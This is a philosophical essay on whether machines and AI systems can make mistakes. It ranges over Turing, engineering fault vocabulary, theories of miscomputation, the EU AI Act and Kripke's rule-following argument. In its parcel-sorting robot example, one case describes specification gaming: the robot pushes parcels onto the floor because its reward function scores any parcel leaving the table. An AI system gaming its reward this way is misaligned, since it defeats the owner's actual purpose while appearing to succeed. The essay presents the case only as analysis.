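# Can AI systems make mistakes, or only fail to meet a specified purpose?

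## What do "error", "mistake" and "failure" mean when said of a machine?

People often say that an artificial intelligence (AI) system made a mistake when it does something unwanted. On one view, this is the wrong word, because a machine can only fail to meet a purpose that somebody set for it. On the opposing view, a system can make mistakes of its own, judged by its own goal, its knowledge or its capacity to notice and correct a failure.

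This dispute is partly about words, because engineers and psychologists have given "error", "mistake" and "failure" different technical meanings. An engineer who says that software never makes mistakes may mean only that the profession keeps that word for people, while a philosopher who says the same thing is probably making a claim about what machines are. "Failure" is the broadest of the three words and covers any outcome that falls short of a stated standard, whatever the cause and whoever set the standard. A bridge, a battery or a chess program can fail. "Mistake" is disputed because calling a failure a mistake attributes it to the agent itself, and people disagree about what must be true of an agent to justify that.

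### Turing's two kinds of error

The claim that machines cannot make mistakes was already familiar when computers were rare. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the English mathematician Alan Turing (1950) grouped it with other objections of the same form: machines may do everything you mention, but no machine will ever do X. Other examples were that no machine would ever be kind, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or learn from experience. He thought people seldom gave reasons for such claims and had generalised from the thousands of machines they had seen, each good for one narrow job.

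Turing first tried reading the objection as a prediction about his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to tell them apart. The interrogator would set some sums and identify the machine by its accuracy. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately give some wrong answers. A specimen dialogue earlier in the paper contains a wrong answer, though Turing does not comment on it. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the reply is 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing added that a mechanical fault in such a machine would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of wrong answer. A wrong sum is therefore not enough to show that the machine is faulty, since it may be working as programmed.

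Turing thought the objection that machines cannot make mistakes confuses errors of functioning with errors of conclusion.

An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave otherwise than its designers intended. Philosophers usually prefer to ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, with a lamp that lights in one of the wheel's three positions. A short table describes the wheel's movement completely by giving the next position for each combination of current position and lever setting. A physical wheel can stick, but the abstract wheel cannot depart from the table because the table defines it. Turing granted that, in this sense, machines can never make mistakes. This follows from the decision to leave breakdowns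 out of the discussion, and it has no bearing on the reliability of real computers.

A machine can make an error of conclusion only when someone attaches a meaning to its output. The lamp on Turing's wheel cannot be false by itself. But if a watchman takes the lit lamp as a sign that the gate is shut, that sign is false whenever the lamp is lit and the gate is open, even if the wheel has moved exactly as the table requires. Turing's own examples were machines that type equations or English sentences. Such a machine might type nothing but "0 = 1". It might also draw conclusions by scientific induction, inferring general rules from the cases it has met, and Turing wrote that we must expect such a method to give wrong results now and then. A few paragraphs earlier, he gave the human example of most English children, who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.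 Those children have generalised from a poor sample, not malfunctioned, and every system that learns from examples runs the same risk.

This refutes the blanket claim, because a machine can work exactly as designed and still output something false. It does not yet show that the falsehood is the machine's own. On Turing's account somebody has to attach a meaning to the output, so a person who thinks that machines only ever fall short of our purposes can say that the meaning was ours as well. Whether an output is an error of conclusion depends on whether it is true, not on whether it serves anyone's purpose. Turing's definition therefore has the odd consequence that the deliberate wrong sums in the imitation game are errors of conclusion, even though the programmers wanted the machine to produce them.

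Turing had gone further three years earlier, when he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* places the remark in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* gives the surrounding argument. Results in mathematical logic, one of them Turing's own, imply that any given machine that answers yes-or-no questions must answer some of them wrongly or never answer them. Some people take this to prove that human mathematicians can do something no machine can. Turing replied that the comparison should treat the machine fairly. Instead of giving no answer, it could give an occasional wrong one, and human mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. If both may be wrong, the theorems no longer favour the human. He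 had made the same connection in 1946, when he wrote of chess that a machine might display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the logician Martin Davis endorses Turing's argument, while the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that mathematicians have access to truths that exist independently of them, denies that human blunders have the significance Turing gave them. For the meaning of "mistake", the useful part of the argument is its modest claim that a method that goes beyond what it can prove will sometimes be wrong, so the errors can't be forbidden without forbidding the method. Fallibility alone does not show that a machine uses such a method, since a machine that types "0 = 1" all day is also fallible.

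### Error, fault and failure in engineering

Engineers have a more practical need for these words, because when a system goes wrong they want to trace the trouble back to something they can repair. The standard vocabulary is ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017), a joint publication of two international standards bodies and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, intended for all systems and software engineering. One can build a chain with three links from its definitions.

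- **Error**: a human action that produces an incorrect result. The vocabulary's example is someone who omits or misinterprets a user requirement when writing a software specification.
- **Fault** (or bug): the manifestation of that error in the software, such as an incorrect step or an incorrect data definition.
- **Failure**: the point at which the system can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within limits laid down beforehand. The definition adds "an externally visible deviation from the system's specification".

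Suppose a programmer who should have written "20 kilograms or less" writes "less than 20 kilograms". That action is the error, and the wrong comparison now in the program is the fault. The failure comes months later, when the first parcel of exactly 20 kilograms arrives and the program rejects it. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, a fault can cause a failure if the running system encounters it. The number of failures that testers see therefore need not equal the number of faults in the program, because testing may miss some faults and a single fault can produce failures that look quite different in different circumstances.

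This chain starts with a person. But the vocabulary collects definitions from several older standards, and it includes two other senses of "error" that don't require a person. One is the difference between a computed, observed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. The other is an erroneous state of the system. Electropedia's *error* (2024), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives only the discrepancy sense and refers the reader to a separate entry for "human error". Its note on causes also reverses part of the chain, since the failure of a component can cause an error within the system. The two orders are compatible as long as we distinguish the failure of a component from the failure of the whole system. For example, a thermometer fails, the temperature recorded by the control program is then in error, and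 the heating system as a whole fails an hour later.

IEEE (1990) is a glossary of software engineering terminology, since replaced by a joint standard of 2010. One convention in it reserves "mistake" for the human action, "fault" for the incorrect step in the program, "failure" for the incorrect result and "error" for the amount by which the result is off. If a programmer's mistake leads a program to compute 12 where the correct answer is 10, the 12 is the failure and the difference of 2 is the error.

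Under that convention, machines do not make mistakes, but this is not evidence that they cannot. A committee gave four things separate names to help engineers find the source of a problem, which is often a programmer. It did not base the names on any finding that machines are incapable of mistakes.

The engineering definition of failure also measures behaviour against the specification, which matters a good deal for AI. If the specification is bad, a program that follows it exactly has not failed by that part of the definition, even if the customer is dissatisfied. ISO/IEC/IEEE allow for this case in a note that faults can occur in incorrect specifications, but the fault is then in a document. The wider sense of "failure", falling short of any stated standard, also covers the customer's complaint, but it requires one to name the standard each time.

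### Slips, lapses and mistakes in people

Psychologists who study human error use a different distinction. Donald Norman defined a slip as meaning to do the right thing but doing something else, and a mistake as carrying out an intention that was wrong for the goal. James Reason, whose book *Human Error* appeared in 1990, used a similar division but separated out lapses, which are failures of memory. He described slips and lapses as failures to carry out a plan, and mistakes as failures of the plan itself.

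A cook who reaches for the sugar but picks up the salt has made a slip. If the cook forgets to switch on the oven, that is a lapse. If the cook burns a cake by baking it for two hours, believing it needs that long, that is a mistake, even though every action went as planned.

So the psychologist's "mistake" is narrower than the one in the old IEEE glossary. A programmer who knows what to type but hits the wrong key has made a mistake in the engineers' sense and a slip in Norman's. The glossary also restricts mistakes to people. Norman and Reason were writing about people too, but they tied the word to having a plan or an intention, a condition that doesn't mention being human.

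This division corresponds only loosely to Turing's, with slips matched to errors of functioning and mistakes to errors of conclusion. Slips happen to people whose nerves and muscles are working properly, and Reason excluded chance interference from his definition of error, so a short circuit has no very good counterpart among slips. A more serious problem is that identifying a slip or a mistake requires a plan to compare the action with. When a machine does something unwanted, whose plan that is depends on whether a machine can have a plan of its own or can only carry out its designers', which is close to the question in dispute.

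### How a learning system gets its task

All these vocabularies were first used for people and for programs that people write line by line. For most current AI systems, engineers instead set up a learning process that produces the behaviour. Explaining where a failure in such a system could come from requires a few machine learning terms, which an invented example will illustrate.

A robot in a parcel depot uses a camera and an arm to sort parcels into numbered chutes. Each parcel has a label showing the number of its chute. The owner wants every parcel to go down the right chute. This is the robot's **intended purpose**, which is what the designers or users want from the system, whether or not they have managed to express it.

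The **specification** is what the designers did manage to express. In ordinary software this is a document. For a learning system it includes everything designers use to tell the system what to do, including written requirements, instructions, examples to learn from and any scoring rule. The sorting robot's engineers supplied training data, made up of photographs of labels, each with the correct number attached, and recordings of human sorters at work. They also supplied a **reward function**, a rule that scores what a learning system does. The robot gets one point for each parcel that leaves its table. The engineers chose this rule because a scale under the table can apply it easily, and because nearly every parcel that left the table in the recordings went down the right chute.

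The **policy** is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each situation, such as how to move given the current camera image and arm position. It consists of a large set of numbers in the robot's software, which are adjusted by a process called **training** rather than written out by an engineer. The robot acts, the reward function assigns points, and a training program changes the numbers slightly so that the actions that led to points become more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. After training comes **deployment**, when the robot goes to work in the depot. Some systems keep learning during deployment, while in others the engineers freeze the policy so that the numbers no longer change.

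Suppose 1,000 parcels leave the table in one day. Of these, 940 go down the right chute, 50 go down a wrong one and 10 end up on the floor. By the owner's standard, the robot failed with 60 parcels. But the reward function gives 1,000 points, one for each parcel. Training uses only these points, so it can't distinguish the 60 failures from the 940 successes.

### Five cases from the parcel table

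Here are five things the robot might do that its owner would not want. Each is a separate example involving the same design, but not necessarily the same machine.

1. A motor in the arm jams halfway through a movement, and the parcel drops.
2. The robot reads a 7 on a label as a 1 and sends the parcel down chute 1.
3. The robot pushes parcels off the edge of the table onto the floor, because that earns points.
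4. While it is still learning the layout of the depot, the robot tries a chute that it has not used before, and the chute turns out to be the wrong one.
5. A customer's printer leaves the same smudge on every label, and the robot misreads that smudged label in the same way every day.

The jammed motor is an error of functioning, because the arm has departed from its design. In the engineers' terms, the hardware has a fault, and dropping the parcel is a failure. If there was a mistake in the old IEEE sense, a person made it, perhaps a technician who skipped an inspection, but there may have been none, since motors wear out. A human sorter whose hand cramps has not made a mistake either. Both sides of the dispute can agree about this case, so it can be set aside.

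When the robot misreads the 7, every part of it works as designed. The label-reading software outputs "1", which means that the label shows a 1, but the label shows a 7. This is Turing's error of conclusion, and it comes from induction, as he expected such errors to. The software generalised from the photographs, and this 7 looked more like the 1s among them. It is also an error in the engineers' sense of a discrepancy. The engineers' chain from human error to fault to failure is harder to apply. The failure is a parcel in the wrong chute, but no programmer wrote an incorrect step that turned 7s into 1s. The nearest thing to a fault is somewhere in the learned numbers, possibly because there were too few photographs of 7s with a short top stroke. If the collection was reasonable and the software reads 999 labels in 1,000 correctly, it is not obvious that anyone did anything wrong.

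The psychologists' terms do not clearly settle the case either. Reason counted perceptual confusions as slips, as when someone mistakes one tube on the bathroom shelf for another, so the robot's misreading could count as one. But the robot then did what its policy prescribes for a parcel marked 1, so one could equally say that the action went to plan and the plan was unfit for this parcel. The case is a failure only by the owner's standard, or by the plain meaning of the digit on the label. The reward function does not help detect the failure, because the robot got its point when the parcel left the table.

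Pushing parcels onto the floor is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the specification in a way that defeats its intended purpose. Trying the unknown chute is exploration, which means taking actions of uncertain value to learn what they yield. The smudged label involves the same kind of false reading as the 7, but it comes back every morning and the robot does the same thing with it each time. In all three cases (3 to 5), the hardware is intact and the parcel leaves the table, which earns the robot a point.

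## Can a machine that runs its program correctly be in error?

When the sorting robot reads a 7 as a 1, every part of it is working as designed, so some philosophers of computing would conclude that it has made no error. A computer does whatever its physical structure makes it do. If people dislike the result, either a part has broken and needs repair, or somebody designed, built, programmed or used the machine badly and is at fault. Neither case seems to involve an error by the machine itself.

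The argument fits most people's experience of ordinary software. Programmers expect to trace a bug to a line of code that somebody wrote, and they are usually right. The strength of the argument depends on whether it covers every place where a computation can go wrong.

### From the owner's wish to the electric current

Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, sorted miscomputations (computations that go wrong) by the level at which they arise. The levels describe one system in increasing detail, from what somebody wants it to do down to the electrical charges moving through a chip. Each level sets the standard for the one below it. The specification has to match the intention, the algorithm (a step-by-step procedure) has to match the specification, the code has to match the algorithm, and the hardware has to carry out the code.

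Suppose the depot wants a program that calculates a customer's bill by multiplying the number of parcels by the price per parcel. Something could go wrong at each level.

| Level | What could go wrong | Who went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Functional specification: what the program is for | An analyst misunderstands the owner and writes that customers pay per address | The analyst |
| Design specification: what it must do in detail | The design omits returned parcels, or has two conflicting rules for them | The system designer |
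| Algorithm design: the steps | The procedure adds the two numbers | Whoever devised the procedure |
| Implementation: the code | A programmer misreads the procedure, or leaves out a bracket | The programmer |
| Execution: the running machine | A memory cell fails and changes a digit | Perhaps nobody |

Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) summarise Fresco and Primiero's technical terms for these problems in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*. A "mistake" is a conceptual error, which always arises from a misunderstanding between people responsible for different levels. A "failure" is a material error, such as a badly formulated requirement. In the design specification, conflicting rules would be a mistake and a missing rule would be a failure. "Slips" are errors of syntax or meaning in the code, and programming tools catch most of them before the program runs. "Operational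 malfunctions" are hardware breakdowns.

In the first four rows of the table, a person made the error, and only the last row concerns the machine. Fresco and Primiero therefore held that a computing system itself can make only errors of functioning, although they also counted the errors in the other rows as miscomputations.

They modelled their division on Turing's, but replaced his errors of conclusion with errors of design. This matters little for a billing program, since a wrong bill from sound hardware usually comes from a bad design. But the false conclusions that Turing expected from induction can occur even if the designers did their work well, and the table has no obvious row for them.

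The scheme also needs a specification to measure the lower levels against. The computer scientist Petricek, in *Miscomputation in Software Development*, notes that malfunction presupposes a specification outside the code, and that large systems rarely have a full one. A character in a dialogue by Petricek (2017) similarly objects that proving programs correct may work for a small mathematical function, but that people starting to build a real system do not yet have a complete specification. We can fall back on what the owner intended, but if the owner never thought about what the bill should be for a returned parcel, there is no intention to use either.

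People sometimes settle the standard for correct use only after a program has been used in a new way. In 2000 Tatsuo Horiuchi, a retired man, started painting pictures in the spreadsheet program Excel to avoid paying for graphics software. That same year Onel de Guzman wrote the "ILOVEYOU" virus, which spread through email by means of macros, small programs that run inside other programs. Buda and colleagues point out that the original specifications provided for neither use, so both count as incorrect under the theory of levels. Excel's developers later improved the drawing tools and promoted Horiuchi's technique, whereas the response to the virus was to block downloaded macros by default. Buda and colleagues would therefore reserve the word "miscomputation", in such cases, for uses that a specification explicitly forbids. Error is still relative to a purpose on this view, but designers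 and users revise the purpose over time.

### Dysfunction and misfunction

Other artefacts can malfunction even when they are well designed, as when a good model of car includes the occasional faulty one. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) asked whether software can malfunction in this way, and divided malfunctions into two kinds to answer the question.

A dysfunction is a failure to do what the artefact is for. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car but sometimes doesn't, so it is unreliable. A cracked windscreen wiper leaves streaks, so it is ineffective. A misfunction is an unwanted side effect of an artefact that still does its job. For example, a camera may take good pictures but overheat, which may burn the photographer.

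Floridi and colleagues prefer to treat "without burning anybody" as a constraint on how a camera does its job, rather than as part of its function. One might object that it is part of the function, which would make the overheating a dysfunction. They reply that the list of harms to avoid would then never end, since one would also have to add that the camera makes no smoke, no foul smell and so on.

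Only some bad side effects are misfunctions. Few people say that a polluting petrol car is malfunctioning, but an oven that scorches the kitchen floor plainly is. According to Floridi and colleagues, the difference is that the oven's effect is avoidable, because other ovens cook just as well without scorching the floor. They add that people may start to regard pollution as a misfunction too as clean cars become available at a similar cost. So whether an artefact misfunctions can depend on what else its makers could have produced.

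Their argument about software relies on the difference between a type, such as a model of camera, and its tokens, the individual cameras.

1. A token dysfunctions if and only if it does its job less reliably or less effectively than people can justifiably expect of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of that model miss as often.
2. Every copy of a program contains the same instructions. If one copy behaves differently from the rest, the cause is the hardware, such as a scratched disc, or another program, such as a faulty compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions).
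3. No copy can therefore be worse than the other copies, so no copy can dysfunction.
4. If all the copies do something unwanted, the trouble lies in the type. But in that case the designers produced the wrong design, and each copy works correctly by the design it actually has.
5. What people call malfunctioning software is therefore a design error, for which only the designer is responsible.

For similar reasons, they deny that a single copy can misfunction. For example, an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file called boot.ini, which was also the name of a file Windows needed to start, and several thousand computers would not start afterwards. There was no normal copy of the update to compare the harmful ones with.

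Floridi and colleagues do allow that a software type can misfunction in a loose sense. For example, a version of Microsoft Word might restart whenever someone types in English, switches to a language written from right to left and then indents the text, while a rival word processor handles the same steps without trouble. Both programs belong to the wider type "word processor", so we can compare them, and by that comparison Word misfunctions. Even then, Floridi and colleagues attribute the problem to the design.

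### A billing program with one wrong sign

*On malfunctioning software* includes an example that poses some difficulty for the argument. A programmer who wants a program to multiply *x* by *y* accidentally writes *x* + *y*. In the depot, a customer who sends 3 parcels at 4 euros each is billed 7 euros instead of 12. (A customer who sends 2 parcels at 2 euros each gets the right bill, since adding and multiplying give 4.) Every copy of the program produces the same figures on every working computer. Floridi and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, we should judge the program against addition, and by that standard it does not malfunction.

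But if addition is the standard, 7 is the right answer and nobody, including the programmer, has done anything wrong. The programmer made an error only if the standard is multiplication, which is what the depot wanted. If we can judge the programmer's work by that standard, it is unclear why we can't judge the bill by it too.

Floridi and colleagues could answer that the design should be judged by what the depot wants, and a copy only by whether it matches the design. This is consistent, but the standard for copies is a choice, and one could choose another. They use a different one themselves when they discuss cameras. If every camera of one model failed to take pictures, they write, one could call the model dysfunctional by comparison with cameras in general. By the same reasoning, the adding program is dysfunctional by comparison with billing programs in general. Engineers who use the standard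 vocabulary would also call the 7-euro bill a failure, because it visibly deviates from the specification. So the claim that software cannot dysfunction holds only if we compare copies with other copies of the same program.

The argument is still partly right. The wrong bill traces back to a plus sign and the person who typed it. A new starter motor can fix a driver's problem, but a new copy of the program would not fix the customer's, because the fault is in the design and only changing the design would remove it. If "the machine made an error" means that the machine contributed something to the wrong bill beyond what the programmer put there, then this machine did not make an error.

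One objection is that the designer may not be the right person to blame either. Buda and colleagues report that de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the view that software is a self-contained product under its engineers' complete control. In the *EVE Online* case, de Haas and Houkes would put part of the responsibility on the Windows engineers, whose system allowed the deletion of a file it needed. Buda and colleagues reply that this only moves the responsibility to other software engineers. That seems correct, and it doesn't undermine the main claim, because the failure is still attributed to people rather than to the machine.

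### Does a computation need a purpose in order to go wrong?

So far, people have set the standard. But brains may compute too, and nobody designed them, so where does the standard for a computation come from in general?

*There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst 2020) sets out, and then attacks, Gualtiero Piccinini's widely discussed answer. On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform digits according to a rule. Digits are physical states, such as ranges of voltage, that the machine's parts respond to differently. "Function" here means a purpose, and something can have a purpose without fulfilling it. An organism's purpose is roughly survival, and an artefact's is some goal of a designer or user. A machine miscomputes when it fails to follow every step of the procedure it is supposed to follow, all the way to the correct output.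 Piccinini lists five standards by which a machine can miscompute: the designer's intentions, the blueprint, what the manufacturer built, correct programming and correct use.

Dewhurst thinks none of the five involves miscomputation. In four of them, the fault lies with a designer, manufacturer, programmer or user. The fifth is hardware that breaks after the machine is built. If the power supply fails, the machine has stopped computing, so it cannot be computing wrongly. A machine that still turns inputs into outputs after the damage is a harder case.

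Suppose the depot's conveyor belt should start only when the safety guard is closed and a worker is pressing the button. This is controlled by an AND gate, a small circuit that gives a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high. Over the years the gate becomes more sensitive, until one high input is enough. It is now an OR gate, and the belt can start with the guard open. Dewhurst accepts that the component has malfunctioned but denies that it miscomputes, because a gate has no access to what its designers wanted. Its structure determines how it responds to voltages, and that structure is the only rule it follows. When the structure changes, so does the rule, and the gate follows the new one perfectly.

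This argument has a serious drawback. If the rule is whatever the machine's structure embodies at the moment, no machine could compute incorrectly, and "computes correctly" would mean only "computes." The argument also assumes that a machine's physical structure determines which rule it is following, which the philosopher Saul Kripke disputed. Dewhurst does not object to the word "miscomputation" in informal speech. He also concedes that on a rival theory, which he rejects, computing means manipulating representations, so a machine that represented its surroundings falsely might count as miscomputing. This concession matters for the misread label.

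Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, had already offered a way to keep miscomputation. He argues that to miscompute is still to compute, just as to misbehave is still to behave, so a theory has to account for both what a damaged machine computes and what it should compute. For Tucker, the machine's internal structure alone determines what it actually computes, whereas the norm comes at least partly from outside, for example from a designer's intentions, an evolutionary history or the machine's role in a larger system. On this view, the worn gate miscomputes because it computes OR when it should compute AND.

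Tucker argues that Piccinini's approach has trouble describing what a broken machine actually computes, because it uses the digits of working machines. Suppose a device should treat 3 volts or less as a 0 and anything above 5 volts as a 1, and should output a 0 when it receives two 1s. A damaged one treats everything up to 6 volts alike. It receives 6 volts on both inputs and puts out 3 volts. If we use the working machine's digits, it has received two 1s and output a 0, which is correct. But the damaged device doesn't distinguish 6 volts from 3, so Tucker thinks we should describe it as receiving two 0s. Only this second description reveals the fault.

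On Tucker's account, internal structure is enough for computation, so a solar system may compute something even though it has no purpose and nobody uses it to compute. Tucker calls this a small disadvantage. For readers who object to it, he sketches a compromise in which a thing must have a purpose to compute at all, but its internal structure still determines what it computes.

Dewhurst and Tucker agree that the gate used to compute AND, that it now computes OR, and that its designers wanted AND. Dewhurst also accepts that this mismatch explains what people usually call miscomputation. They disagree about whether a norm from outside the machine belongs in an account of computing, which for the depot is mostly a matter of classification. But Tucker also takes the norm from outside the machine, and that is what matters for the larger dispute. On his theory, a damaged brain can miscompute without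 having a designer, because evolution can supply the norm. A manufactured robot miscomputes only by the norms of the people who made or use it, or of a larger system that it serves.

### When nobody wrote the rule

An investigator can point to the plus sign in the billing program, but the robot's label reader has no comparable line of code. It is a neural network, a program that runs on learned numbers called weights.

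Buda and colleagues conclude that a trained model has no functional specification level of its own, because its function emerges from the training data. They propose examining a three-part system: the training sample, the training engine (the program that adjusts the weights) and the learned model. Anything wrong with the sample or the engine is a design error, such as too few photographs or conflicting engine settings. The old argument still applies to these errors, since people chose the photographs and the settings.

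The learned model can go wrong in two further ways. It can make an error of prediction, where its answer differs from the truth, or an error of justification, where its answer is right for the wrong reasons. Buda and colleagues describe a classifier that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. Many of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and an analysis showed that the classifier was relying on the background. A label reader might likewise rely on the brown tape that one customer always puts on parcels for chute 7, and its answers would be correct until the customer bought different tape.

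A model can make wrong predictions even if its design contains no error. It learns from a limited number of examples, so it can only approximate the rule behind them. The input may also not contain enough information. Suppose a smear makes some 7s and some 1s look identical to the camera, and 60 per cent of the labels with this appearance are really 7s. The best possible rule is to answer "7" every time, and it will be wrong for 40 per cent of them. Statisticians use the term "Bayes error" for the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach. Buda and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all classification algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible datasets. This is weaker support, because the average includes datasets that no depot would produce.

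A model can therefore give a false answer even when the engineers chose good photographs, good settings and a good training method. According to the argument at the start of this section, an error comes from either a broken part or a person who did something badly, but this case involves neither.

This doesn't yet tell us what makes the answer wrong. If the weights set the standard, as Dewhurst's reasoning about the gate would suggest, the network is never wrong. The training data come closest to stating what the network should do, but they can conflict with the truth. Buda and colleagues give the example of a system that classifies faces by gender and has to classify a man with feminine features. Labelling him female would fit the pattern in its training data but be false, while labelling him male would be true but have little support in the data. The engineers in the depot would face the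 same choice if someone had accidentally labelled a photograph of a 7 as a 1. They would correct the label rather than redefine the digit, so the labelled photographs cannot be their final standard.

A user's instructions can also set a standard, and it may conflict with the maker's. Buda and colleagues asked Microsoft's image generator for "A person holding a knife" and got cartoon figures with wooden spoons, though requests for a person with a spoon or a fork produced realistic pictures of people. They saw comparable results in 64 tests between August 2024 and May 2025. When they added "in the kitchen" to the prompt, they got realistic pictures again. They suspect that an automatic step meant to prevent violent or racially biased images caused the change. If they are right, the system failed by the user's standard but at least partly succeeded by the maker's. They therefore distinguish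 implementation miscomputations, in which the system carries out the designer's intentions badly, from instruction miscomputations, in which the output conflicts with what the user asked for or knows. Tucker observes in a footnote that a device under conflicting norms can miscompute by one of them and not by another.

All these workable standards refer to what people want from the system or to the facts they want it to get right. The purpose-relative view therefore still holds for trained networks, but only without the assumption that whenever a system fails on working hardware, a person did something wrong.

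### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. It defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve this purpose. The depot owner's private wish would not count unless it matched the provider's documents.

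The Act's definition of a "serious incident", by contrast, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition includes incidents as well as malfunctions, a system could presumably be involved in a serious incident while working just as its documents describe. Lawmakers did not need to decide whether a machine can make a mistake of its own, because the Act's duties fall on people and organisations.

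### The jammed motor and the misread 7

The theories above largely agree about the case where the motor in the robot's arm jams and the parcel drops (case 1), and none of them gives a reason to say that the robot made a mistake. Fresco and Primiero would call it an operational malfunction. Floridi and colleagues would say that the arm dysfunctions, provided that other arms of the same model do better. If all of them jam under a normal load, the fault is in the type, because the designers chose too weak a motor. Neither Dewhurst nor Tucker would find a miscomputation, since the software sent the right command and the motor doesn't compute anything.

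These accounts disagree about the misread 7 (case 2). Every copy of the label reader would give the same answer to the same image, so by the argument of Floridi and colleagues no copy is dysfunctional, and we should look for a design error. If comparable readers on the market handle such 7s without difficulty, the engineers could have avoided the problem. But if the best available readers also misread the label, it is hard to say what the engineers should have done differently. Dewhurst would add that the network followed its weights. Tucker would say that it miscomputed, provided the norm is that a 7 should be read as a "7".

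That norm may not be what the engineers specified. Suppose they required the robot to read at least 999 in 1,000 labels correctly, and it does. The misread 7 is then one of the errors the specification allows, but the parcel is still in the wrong chute and the answer "1" is still false.

The view that machine error is always a departure from what designers specified is too strong. Its defenders can appeal instead to the intended purpose, since the owner wanted every parcel in the right chute and this one isn't. That explains why the chute is wrong, but it explains less well why the answer "1" is wrong. The label shows a 7 whatever the owner wants, and "1" would still be false if the owner secretly hoped for misdirected parcels. Defenders can still reply, as they could to Turing, that the output got its meaning from people.

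## Can behaviour alone show that a machine has made a mistake?

Suppose the parcel depot has closed, its owner has died and a fire has destroyed the records. Years later, a technician finds the robot still sorting parcels. She can watch it for as long as she likes, but nobody can tell her what it is for. Could she work out from its behaviour which of its actions are mistakes?

The technician has observed the robot move 1,000 parcels, 940 of them down the chute shown on the label. If she concludes that the robot presumably sorts by label and got the other 60 wrong, she is treating the 940 movements as the rule and the 60 as exceptions. That is an interpretation, and she needs a reason for it.

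### Plus and quus

The best-known argument that behaviour cannot supply such a reason comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which presents it as Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke. It is about people first. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

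- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

If she meant quus, she should have answered 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that her memory is perfect, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains. But he asks what made it true that she meant plus, given that all her past answers fit both functions. The choice of 57 doesn't matter, because for everyone there is some number larger than any they have added.

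She might reply that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic can then ask how she knows that "count" meant counting, rather than something that matches counting only for small heaps. The sceptic can ask the same question about any further instruction she cites.

The robot can be in the same position. Suppose the depot opened with 56 chutes. For the first year, the robot's behaviour fits both the rule "use the chute on the label" and the rule "use the chute on the label if the number is below 57, and otherwise use chute 5". Then the depot adds more chutes, and the robot sends a parcel for chute 68 down chute 5. This is an error under the first rule but correct under the second. If the technician keeps watching, she will learn what the robot does with high numbers, but not what it should do with them.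 Perhaps the robot sorts by label and has a defect, or perhaps the owner wanted chute 5 to take the overflow.

So even if she knew what the robot would do in every possible situation, she would still need a standard. Some philosophers, called dispositionalists, hold that knowing all this would be enough, at least for people. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain conditions. For example, a glass is disposed to shatter when a rock hits it, even if no rock ever does. On this view, a person means plus if they are disposed to answer with the sum.

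Kripke objected that dispositions are finite (some numbers are too long to take in during a lifetime), that they concern what people *will* say rather than what they *should* say, and that people can be disposed to make errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) uses the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and so gives 28 as the sum of 19 and 19. We want to say that Smith adds badly, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function for which 28 is the right answer. The more regular a failure is, the more it looks like success at following another rule, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify mistakes by their repetition.

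### What counts as breaking down

Kripke extended the argument to machines, briefly in the book and at more length in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) gives an account based on a transcript of one lecture. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their role in a system, much like the states of a computer program. His objection begins with ordinary computers.

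A multiplication program covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, but a physical machine has limited memory and parts that wear out, so its actual outputs never match the whole multiplication function. When we say that it multiplies, we mean that it would give the right product if it had enough memory and nothing malfunctioned. But according to Kripke, a machine is malfunctioning only if it isn't doing what it is supposed to do, and physics does not deal with what things are supposed to do. We can use physics to determine whether a machine departs from a given program, but not which program to judge it by.

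Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, presents the problem as circular. To find out which function a machine computes, we have to idealise its behaviour by ignoring breakdowns, but we can't tell which events are breakdowns until we know which function it computes. Asking what the machine would have done if it had not malfunctioned doesn't help, because we would be assuming that we can already recognise a malfunction. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, points out that a machine with a stuck gear could be perfectly running an eccentric program under which a freely turning gear would be a defect. A reader commenting on Feser's post gave the more familiar example of a fuse, which does its job by burning out, whereas an ordinary wire that melts at the same current has failed.

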